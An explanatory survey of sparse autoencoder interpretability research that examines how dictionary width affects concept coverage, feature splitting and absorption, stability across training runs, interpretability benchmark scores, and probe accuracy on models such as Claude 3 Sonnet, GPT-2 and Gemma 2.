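Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. An explanation about mid-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

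They applied this test to chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts that have unambiguous single-word names and vary widely in how often they appear in text. Coverage rose with each increase in width, from 1 million latents to 4 million and then 34 million, but even the largest dictionary had gaps. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share may be a little higher, because the test could overlook a borough's latent if it fell outside the top five on that one token or got a vague explanation.

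Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which half of concepts had a latent was slightly below one over the number of live latents.

| Width | Live latents | A concept probably has its own latent if it appears at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | once per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens |
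| 34 million | 12 million | once per 12 million tokens |

The threshold was similar in all four categories. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The number of live latents therefore predicts coverage better than nominal width does. Going from 1 million to 34 million latents multiplied the width by 32 but extended coverage only to concepts about 12 times rarer.

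Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law, the tendency of the nth most common item in a collection to be about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary covers concepts in order of frequency, the rarest concept it covers would have a frequency proportional to 1/N. This would explain the rule's shape, but not why its constant is so close to one. The frequencies are also rough, because the researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, which misses names followed by a comma and counts the verb "lead" as the metal.

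They also couldn't tell whether the SAEs' training data or Sonnet's matters, because the two mixtures were very similar. If the SAE's data matters, training on specialised text could bring out rare concepts without any extra width. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), SAEs trained on a set of bird photographs had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which very few of the photographs show. This hints that the SAE's data matters, but it is a single failure case, and the image model may not represent purple underparts distinctly either.

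### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, then by the frequency rule a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to have one for it. That is about 80 times as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary has. If the same proportion of latents died, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total.

The training data would have to grow too. Suppose an SAE must see a concept $m$ times to learn a latent for it. In $T$ training tokens, a concept with frequency $1/N$ appears $T/N$ times, so

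$$\frac{T}{N} \ge m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \ge mN$$

If every concept takes the same number of examples, $m$, to learn, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of latents. A concept that appears once per billion tokens would occur only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used for its widest SAE. If learning a latent takes 1,000 examples, the SAE would need a trillion tokens to learn that concept.

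This is faster than the $n^{0.65}$ growth that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4, but they tracked average reconstruction error, and very rare concepts contribute almost nothing to that average. An SAE could look fully trained by that measure well before it had learned its rarest latents.

Templeton and colleagues point out that several latents can together express a concept that has no latent of its own, so the reconstruction can still include it. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City. A narrow dictionary may therefore contain more information than its coverage score indicates. When a wider dictionary gains a latent for New York City, its coverage score rises even if its reconstructions contain nothing new.

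### One San Francisco latent becomes eleven

Anthropic's dictionary of 1 million latents has a latent for San Francisco. In the same region of activation space, the 4-million dictionary has two latents and the 34-million dictionary has eleven, each for something more specific. This is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents with similar directions replace a broad one.

The number of live latents in the dictionary grew about 12-fold over the same range, so the San Francisco latents kept roughly the same share. If every latent had split like this, none would have been left for new concepts. But Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. They chose these examples for illustration, so we can't use them to estimate how common each outcome is.

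Splitting also happens in much smaller models. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and found one weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 latents. A dictionary of 49,152 had separate latents for individual days and some that covered several days. The weekday direction from the smaller dictionary was close to the average of the single-day directions.

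GPT-2 may still have a general concept of a weekday. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. If so, splitting is poor evidence about how the subject model organises them.

### Sorting new latents from refinements

To measure how much of a wider dictionary is new, Bussmann and Leask compared each of its latents' decoder directions with those in the narrower dictionary and found the highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). Latents with a best match above 0.7 count as "reconstruction" latents, meaning that the narrower dictionary already covers them, and the rest count as novel.

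To check this division, they added latents from the wider SAE to the narrower one, one at a time and without removing anything. If the narrower SAE lacks what a latent represents, adding it should lower the error. If the narrower SAE already has it, the reconstruction will include it twice and the error should rise. The table shows the results of adding each of the 1,536 latents in one SAE to an SAE with 768 latents.

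| Type of latent | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent fires on "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrower SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The wider SAE's error is 18% lower than the narrower SAE's original error, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement, although adding them also increases the number of active latents.

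Bussmann and Leask summarise their results as about 65% reconstruction latents and 35% novel ones. The 35% figure understates how much of the extra width is used for something new, because a wider dictionary also has to cover what the narrower one did. If a dictionary doubles from 1,000 latents to 2,000, those proportions give 700 novel latents and 1,300 that cover what the original 1,000 did. Provided that the wider dictionary dropped nothing, 700 of the 1,000 added latents represent something new and only 300 make finer divisions. In the pair above, the novel share is higher, at 657 of 768 added latents, or 86%.

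Bussmann and Leask found that the number of distinct directions grew almost as fast as SAE width. They pooled latents from SAEs of increasing size, keeping only those with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent already in the pool. The pool had 1,425 latents after they added the SAE with 1,536 latents, and 40,214 after they added what must have been the one with 49,152. The pool therefore grew 28-fold while the width grew 32-fold.

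These figures probably overstate how many new concepts there are. The 0.7 cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, as Bussmann and Leask acknowledge, and on two Gemma Scope SAEs the best cut-off was 0.4. A latent can also count as novel when it only combines old ones. An equal mix of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so it barely counts as old, but a mix of three has a similarity of 0.58 and counts as novel. The error test should catch most of these mixtures but not all, because these SAEs used an L1 penalty. The penalty makes reconstructions too short, so adding even a redundant latent can sometimes lower the error.

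### Latents built out of other latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that some latents in wider SAEs each closely resembled several latents in a narrower one, which doesn't fit the idea of one broad latent splitting into many.

They explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the larger dictionary because it is sparser, even though it contains no new information and no longer has a latent for "blue".

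To test whether latents in a real SAE combine simpler concepts, researchers trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 latents, called meta-latents. The Albert Einstein latent broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The Android latent broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

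The meta-latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in a wide dictionary often combine latents from a narrow one, and that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible concepts.

The first part of that conclusion is only partly supported. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, and the other 45% could be specific to each latent. An Einstein latent might well consist of "famous German scientist" plus something that belongs only to Einstein. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the four wrong options were random latents, so knowing the general topic would usually be enough. A harder and more informative test would use similar latents as the options, such as Einstein and Heisenberg.

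### Broad latents can survive, or come back

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that most broad latents survive as a dictionary widens, although the color example suggests that they disappear. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, at the same 0.7 cut-off. Larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones.

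The surviving latents make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so this result provides little information about what the other 98% represent. Many of those seem to be subdivisions. In the largest SAE on one of the models, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent represents a narrower case of the other's concept, such as potatoes under food, or hash browns under potatoes.

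Their theory also predicts that some lost latents return. Suppose the subject model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every dog or cat is also a pet.

- With one latent to spare, the SAE learns something close to "pet".
- With two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general latent disappears.
- With three, it can represent all three concepts separately.

Words beginning with "a" followed this pattern. The SAE with 512 latents had a latent for them. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent did not activate on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". In the SAE with 131,072 latents, a general latent activated on at least 93% of each group.

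However, the wider SAEs also had more active latents, with k rising from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs the same k as the widest, the general latent no longer disappeared, so in this case splitting came mostly from allowing too few active latents. Too little pressure towards sparsity can also distort the count of features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that, in a toy network with a known number of features, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary widened under moderate L1 penalties but kept growing under a very weak one. Both results suggest checking that the sparsity is suitable before counting concepts at different widths. Peng and colleagues' results come from embeddings of whole texts, and they have yet to test the theory on the residual stream.

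In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found much more splitting in transcoders trained on a small language model. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 32,000 increased the number of live latents almost in proportion, and 57% of the narrower transcoder's latents had more than one match in the wider one.

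Transcoders and SAEs keep using more latents as they get wider. In contrast, a new method that decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations used between 6,500 and 7,000 components, even when its developers gave it eight times the capacity. This suggests that the growth in latents partly reflects how transcoders and SAEs work, rather than how many parts the model has. But the plateau may not be the true number of parts either, because repeated runs of the new method agreed with one another less than repeated runs of transcoders trained in the usual way.

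### Do repeated runs find the same latents?

If two SAEs of the same width find different latents, some of the "novel" latents in a wider SAE may be there by chance. Leask and colleagues checked this for their GPT-2 SAEs and found that 94% of latents had a match between SAEs of the same width, so chance would explain only about 6 percentage points of the novelty they found.

Other SAEs agree much less. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, two runs shared 30% of their latents. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,000 latents, they shared 42%, and about 35% of latents appeared in only one of nine runs. Agreement fell as the dictionary widened and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more, which helps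 explain the 94%. The test was also stricter, because shared latents had to match in both their encoder and decoder directions. By that standard, most latents in a wide TopK dictionary would look novel even next to another of the same width.

But different latents don't always represent different concepts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and compared latents only by the directions they write. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With 16,384 latents, about half were stable and a tenth unstable. The unstable ones fired less often and contributed much less to reconstruction. Many responded to word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. As a group, though, the unstable latents spanned nearly the same part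 of activation space in every run, so different runs seem to divide the same region in different ways.

The training method in *Aligned Training* (2026) raises agreement between runs by fixing the relationship between the direction each latent detects and the direction it writes, which also nearly eliminates dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents that recurred most often across runs and built a new SAE from them, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

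They also measured stability at several widths, on three subject models.

| Subject model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% | 48% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | 45% | 43% | 8% | 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 32% | 6% | 47% |

The stable share fell in all three cases, but the number of stable latents still rose. On Gemma, it rose 3.4-fold, from about 9,200 to 31,600, for four times the width. Even on Pythia, the worst of the nine combinations of model and layer tested, it rose about 2.5-fold. But unstable latents made up about 60% of the increase in width there, so most of what the wider Pythia dictionary added depended on the particular run. In the other eight combinations, they made up at most about 13% of the increase. Latents that do reappear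 may still be refinements, since a split into seven weekday latents, for example, could be just as reproducible as a new concept.

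## Do interpretability scores rise with width?

Most scores for individual latents rise with width. In OpenAI's tests, simple patterns predicted latents' activations better in wider SAEs, and on later benchmarks language models also explained those latents better. But latents in wider SAEs are more likely to miss cases of the concept they seem to represent. Part of the rise in scores may also come from how researchers calculate them, because text that activates a rare, specific latent is easy to tell apart from random text.

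### Explaining latents with short token patterns

Gao and colleagues wanted a test that penalises explanations for being too broad. In an older automated test, an explanation covering every use of "stop" could score highly for a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Detecting overly broad English explanations would have taken a huge amount of computation, because a large language model would have had to apply each one to a lot of text.

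"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that needs little compute and explains a latent with short token patterns. It takes up to 16 passages on which the latent fires and cuts each down to the shortest ending that still triggers the latent at no less than half its original strength. It then replaces tokens with padding, and any position where this makes no difference becomes a wildcard. Precision is the share of the patterns' matches on which the latent fires. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that the patterns match, measured on other passages.

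On GPT-2 small, the average latent was easier to explain in SAEs with more latents in total and fewer active at once. An SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512 also scored well, but only because many of its latents fire on so many tokens that a trivial pattern predicts them.

Gao and colleagues then replaced the latents' real values with those the patterns predicted, and ran GPT-2 on the result. The model's loss was lower with wider and sparser SAEs. This is better evidence than the average score because it weights each latent by its effect on the model's predictions. But token patterns can't describe anything abstract, so some of the improvement may come from wider SAEs having more latents for particular words and phrases. When the researchers calculated more general explanation scores for 400 random latents per SAE, they saw no clear trend.

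### How many outputs does one latent affect?

If a latent represents one meaningful thing, removing it should change only a few of the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by setting one active latent at a time to zero and recording the change in the model's score for every vocabulary token, at that position and later ones, 16 positions in all. They subtracted the median change at each position, joined the results into one long vector $v$, and computed

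$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\|v\|_1}{\|v\|_2}\right)^2$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $T$ is 16. If removing a latent changed 10 out of 100 scores equally and left the rest alone, the result would be 10%.

The latents scored 10–14%, compared with 60% for single entries of the residual stream and about 64% for random vectors. This is a big improvement, but 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens at each position. Effects generally became sparser as the dictionary widened. They also became sparser as k rose, until the trend reversed at k = 512, where the SAE has many dense latents.

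The two tests give similar results for width but different results for sparsity. Token patterns work better when fewer latents are active, but each latent's effects become more specific when more are active, up to a point.

### Which scores rise in SAEBench, and which fall?

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most researchers judged new SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. They trained over 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 from about 20 to several hundred. The SAEs covered seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, p-annealing (which changes the sparsity penalty during training), BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens) and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK. They also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents.

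The table shows how scores change with width for non-Matryoshka SAEs. For their own SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues averaged results across L0 values between 40 and 200.

| Score | What it measures | Trend with width |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the subject model predicts text from the reconstruction | Rises |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written explanation predicts where a latent fires | Rises |
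| Sparse probing | How accurately one latent predicts a label, over 35 tasks | Little overall change |
| Feature absorption | How much specific latents take over from a general one | Gets worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier | Falls in most architectures |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | Falls in most architectures |

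In Gemma Scope, the scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability kept rising as width increased to a million latents, while absorption and the two deletion scores kept getting worse.

Two more SAEBench scores seem to depend mostly on things other than width. One measures whether suppressing some latents lowers Gemma's accuracy on dangerous biology without lowering it on other subjects. In the deepest Gemma Scope layers tested, this score was close to zero at every width. The other, RAVEL, measures whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing the rest, such as putting Paris in Japan but keeping its language French. RAVEL scores generally rise with L0.

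Sparse probing scores are hard to interpret because they fall in a narrow range. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports a single-latent accuracy of 0.72 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, but rerunning the test with a new random seed changes the score enough that differences below 0.035 are hard to distinguish from noise. The effect of width also depends on the layer. In Karvonen and colleagues' first round of results, wider dictionaries were strictly worse at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, but results were mixed at layer 19.

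### Are the falling deletion scores real?

The spurious correlation removal test trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The test then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much this improves accuracy on a balanced set of biographies.

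Most SAE architectures did worse on this test with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents deleted from 5 to 500. The test usually deletes 20 latents, which would leave most of gender in place if a wide SAE spread it over 60, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the drop. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting and absorption leave concepts poorly isolated in wide SAEs. ReLU SAEs improved with width, though they had the lowest scores to begin with.

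However, the scores may be faulty. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell during training when the test deleted 500 latents, so an untrained SAE would look better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. When ten latents were deleted, the targeted probe perturbation score had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones.

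Sparse probing did much better on the same artificial data. On tasks that combined features the SAEs could and couldn't represent, its correlation with that match was between 0.55 and 0.82. All these SAEs had 4,096 latents, so the experiment doesn't directly test comparisons between widths. But a score that can rank a perfect dictionary below a flawed one is weak evidence that wider dictionaries are worse, which leaves absorption as the main evidence against them.

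### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word, a good test because the right answer is always known. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the whole activation) for each letter on Gemma 2 2B, then found the Gemma Scope latent that best matched each probe. No SAE's latents did as well as the probes.

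In an SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 3, one latent seems to detect words starting with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", where another latent that detects that word fires instead.

The "short" latent carries the missing first-letter information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues deleted the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. When they removed the S component from the latent's direction beforehand, deleting the latent had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general latent's function.

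Someone browsing examples of the S latent would see only words starting with S and would probably conclude that it detects all of them. That mistake would matter more if a latent seemed to detect deception and someone relied on it to flag deception.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose the activation on "short" is $p + c$, where $p$ is the direction for "starts with S", $c$ is the direction for everything else about the word, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. An SAE can reconstruct this activation perfectly in two ways:

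| | Active latents | Sum of their values |
|---|---|---|
| One latent writes $p$ and another writes $c$ | 2 | 2 |
| A single latent writes $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1.41 |

Absorption improves the training objective in L1, L0 and TopK SAEs. Using a single latent instead of two lowers both the sum of the activations and the number of active latents, so an L1 or L0 penalty is smaller. TopK has no penalty, but using a single latent frees one of the k places for something else in the activation, which lowers the error.

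Adding capacity doesn't remove the incentive to absorb one feature into another. Chanin and colleagues built a toy problem with four features and an SAE with four latents, enough for one each. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Absorption lowered the average number of active latents from 0.40 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy.

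Extra width can make absorption worse. A narrow dictionary may have no latent for "short", so the general S latent has to fire on it. A wider dictionary has latents for rarer words, and the general latent can stop firing on those words. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the closest equivalent no longer fired on "Lily", because Lily now had its own latent. Reconstruction error can still fall as width grows, because the new latent represents both the name and its femininity.

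Chanin and colleagues measured absorption across Gemma Scope by counting words that the probe classified correctly, all the main latents for the word's first letter missed, and one other latent clearly accounted for. They divided this count by the number of words the probe classified correctly to get the absorption rate. The rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher in sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues consider the rate an underestimate because it excludes cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents together account for the word. SAEBench's version includes both kinds of case.

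Training length and dead latents also affect the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases during training. Their wide SAEs were probably further from convergence than their narrow ones, so the effect of width may be larger than they measured. They first reported unusually low absorption in ReLU SAEs, then found that better-trained ReLU SAEs had the highest absorption of any type. The original SAEs had many dead latents, which can't absorb anything.

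### Matryoshka SAEs: several dictionaries in one

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training objective to discourage absorption. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and trained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 to reconstruct the activation. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. A small extra term revives dead latents.

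Suppose the "starts with S" latent is number 500 and the "short" latent is number 40,000, which only the full dictionary includes. If the S latent stops firing on "short", the reconstructions from the four smaller dictionaries lose the information that the word starts with S, and the loss rises. General latents therefore do best early in the order, where they have to cover every case, and later latents can add detail.

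At an average of 40 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same width:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Absorption score (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The extra error of 0.02 is small, but it is about as much as halving the width from 64,000 to 32,000 latents added in the Llama 3.1 8B runs described earlier, which had similar error levels. The Matryoshka SAEs also took about 50% longer to train, but their absorption was about 90% lower. At higher L0, they preserved the model's predictions about as well as the other SAEs despite their worse reconstruction.

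Matryoshka SAEs also did better on sparse probing than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, and the two types had about equal automated interpretability scores. Matryoshka SAEs had much better deletion scores, but those scores failed on artificial data, so the absorption result is more convincing.

Most of the Matryoshka SAEs' scores improved or held steady between 4,000 and 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that their absorption got only slightly worse with width, while spurious correlation removal generally improved. Their advantages over other SAEs are clearest on Gemma with L0 between 40 and 200. Above an L0 of 200, they are often no better than the others, and on the much smaller Pythia-160M, their lead in spurious correlation removal disappears.

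Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, which also uses a Matryoshka loss, includes dictionaries about 15 times wider than the ones Bussmann and colleagues tested.

### Wider SAEs miss more than first letters

First letters are an unusual kind of concept, so findings about absorption there might not apply to latents in general. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a broader test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires and asked it to write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

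In Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of the 2B model, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so latents in the wider SAEs missed about twice as many of the passages. The decline remained after controlling for how often latents fire. Sensitivity was slightly higher in SAEs with more latents active at once, which also have less absorption.

Most of the latents' failures to fire seem to be genuine misses, not cases where the language model misunderstood what the latents respond to. People rated passages that had failed to trigger easily explained latents, without knowing where the passages came from. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did trigger the latent.

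The researchers had to leave out latents that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens or stopped firing on shortened passages. This removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. We therefore know little about the rare latents that make up much of a wide dictionary.

Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven architectures from SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs. This suggests that nested training only partly solves the problem seen in the first-letter tests. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training also does not ensure that different training runs find the same latents.

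### What does an interpretability score of 0.84 mean?

In SAEBench's version of automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini tests its explanation of a latent on 14 new passages, four on which the latent fires and ten chosen at random. The score is the share of passages the model classifies correctly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports an average score of 0.839 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents.

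If none of the random passages triggers the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would score 10/14, or 0.71. A score of 0.84 is a little under halfway from 0.71 to a perfect 1.

Interpretability scores rise fairly consistently with width. In addition to SAEBench, *CE-Bench* (2025) found a strong upward trend in its own predicted interpretability scores across 15 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Repeated scoring of one SAE gives similar results, so differences above about 0.016 are unlikely to be noise.

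But the test probably gets easier as latents become more specific. If a latent fires only on "don't stop", the explanation "stop" would still give the right answer for nearly every random passage, because few of them contain the word. Testing the latent on other uses of "stop" would expose the mistake. Random passages also hide absorption, because they rarely contain the particular word that an S latent misses.

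In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, Tian and colleagues found that 82 (6%) of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 fired on at most half of the similar passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. A latent with a high score is therefore usually reliable. But the correlation between interpretability score and sensitivity, the share of similar passages on which a latent fires, was only 0.24, and the average score can rise while average sensitivity falls.

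Rare latents are a problem here too. SAEBench draws its examples from two million tokens, so a latent that fires once per million tokens would appear about twice. For a dictionary with a million latents or more, the score may mostly describe the latents that fire more often.

### High scores on a model that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs also appear to find interpretable latents in transformers with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Karvonen and colleagues followed up by comparing SAEs with 16,000 latents on Pythia-1B before and after the model was trained. Interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model.

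Even in a model with random weights, different words produce different activations, and a latent that detects a single word is easy to explain. A high score shows that latents respond to recognisable patterns, but those patterns may come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. A wider SAE that used its extra latents to detect individual words could therefore score well even if we learned little about the model from it.

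Sparse probing separated the two models much more clearly. The SAEs on the random model did about as well as single entries of the residual stream, or worse. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because the random model's activations contain less information. A probe reading the whole residual stream reached 84% accuracy on the random model and 94% on the trained one.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that random dictionaries matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. If that result holds up, small gains in these scores from extra width would mean very little. *AbsTopK* (2025) leaves the automated interpretability score out of an SAEBench evaluation because others have questioned the score's reliability.

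### A badly chosen L0 can hide what width does

Automated interpretability scores tend to be better at low L0, while absorption and sensitivity are worse. Chanin and colleagues' results on the first-letter task show why these can occur together. Latents in low-L0 SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, meaning they fired on the right letter but missed many words. At high L0, latents fired on most of the right words but also on wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half, though it varied by letter.

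Even when two SAEs are compared at the same L0, that L0 may suit neither. At an L0 of 20, a wide SAE's latents may get excellent explanations but miss much of what they appear to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found no L0 that was best for every score and suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

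## Do wider dictionaries give better probes?

Probes predict a label, such as whether an email is spam, from a model's activations. Wider SAEs give somewhat better probes in some tests and slightly worse ones in others, and the number of active latents seems to matter more than width. At every width tested, probes on SAE latents rarely beat probes on the raw activations. Latents have been more useful for spotting flaws in labelled data, although simpler methods can find many of the same flaws.

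### The best single latent on 61 tasks

Gao and colleagues reasoned that a good dictionary should contain latents for features that the subject model very likely has, such as sentiment or the language of a text. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, including product reviews, news topics and people's occupations. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to every latent separately and kept the lowest loss:

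$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label (0 or 1), $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before the activation function, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted value into a probability. A probe that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.693.

On GPT-2 small, the probe loss generally improved as the dictionary widened. Raising k, the number of active latents, also helped at first, but the loss had worsened again by k = 512. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs. On GPT-4, the best latents did better than the best single entries of the residual stream, which had an average loss of 0.600.

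That baseline is weak, since nobody would choose to probe a single entry of the residual stream. A linear probe on the whole activation would be a fairer comparison, and with enough data it would be very unlikely to do worse than a single latent. Before the activation function, a latent's value is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so every one-latent probe in this test is itself a linear probe. The test therefore measures whether SAE training, which uses no labels, found a direction close to the best one.

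A wider dictionary also has more directions to choose from. Even if the extra latents pointed in random directions, the best fit could only improve, so some of the trend with width may simply reflect the larger choice. Gao and colleagues call the metric quite noisy and say that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

### Width hardly matters on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on Gemma 2 9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks ranged from detecting the phrase "living room" to predicting whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they picked the latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on those latents at the last token.

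They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Narrower SAEs gave slightly better probes on average, but performance barely changed with width. A higher L0 clearly helped, and so did using more latents in the probe. SAEBench's one-latent scores also changed little with width overall. The average across probe sizes could hide opposite trends, though. A wide dictionary might do worse with one latent and better with a few hundred.

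Later work on spam detection is consistent with this but doesn't isolate width. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that an SAE with 262,000 latents did worse than one with 16,384. The wider SAE also had a lower L0 (259 compared with 408), which could explain the difference. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) gives more evidence that L0 matters. Its new type of SAE gave the best probes at an L0 of 320, whether the dictionary had 16,000 or 32,000 latents.

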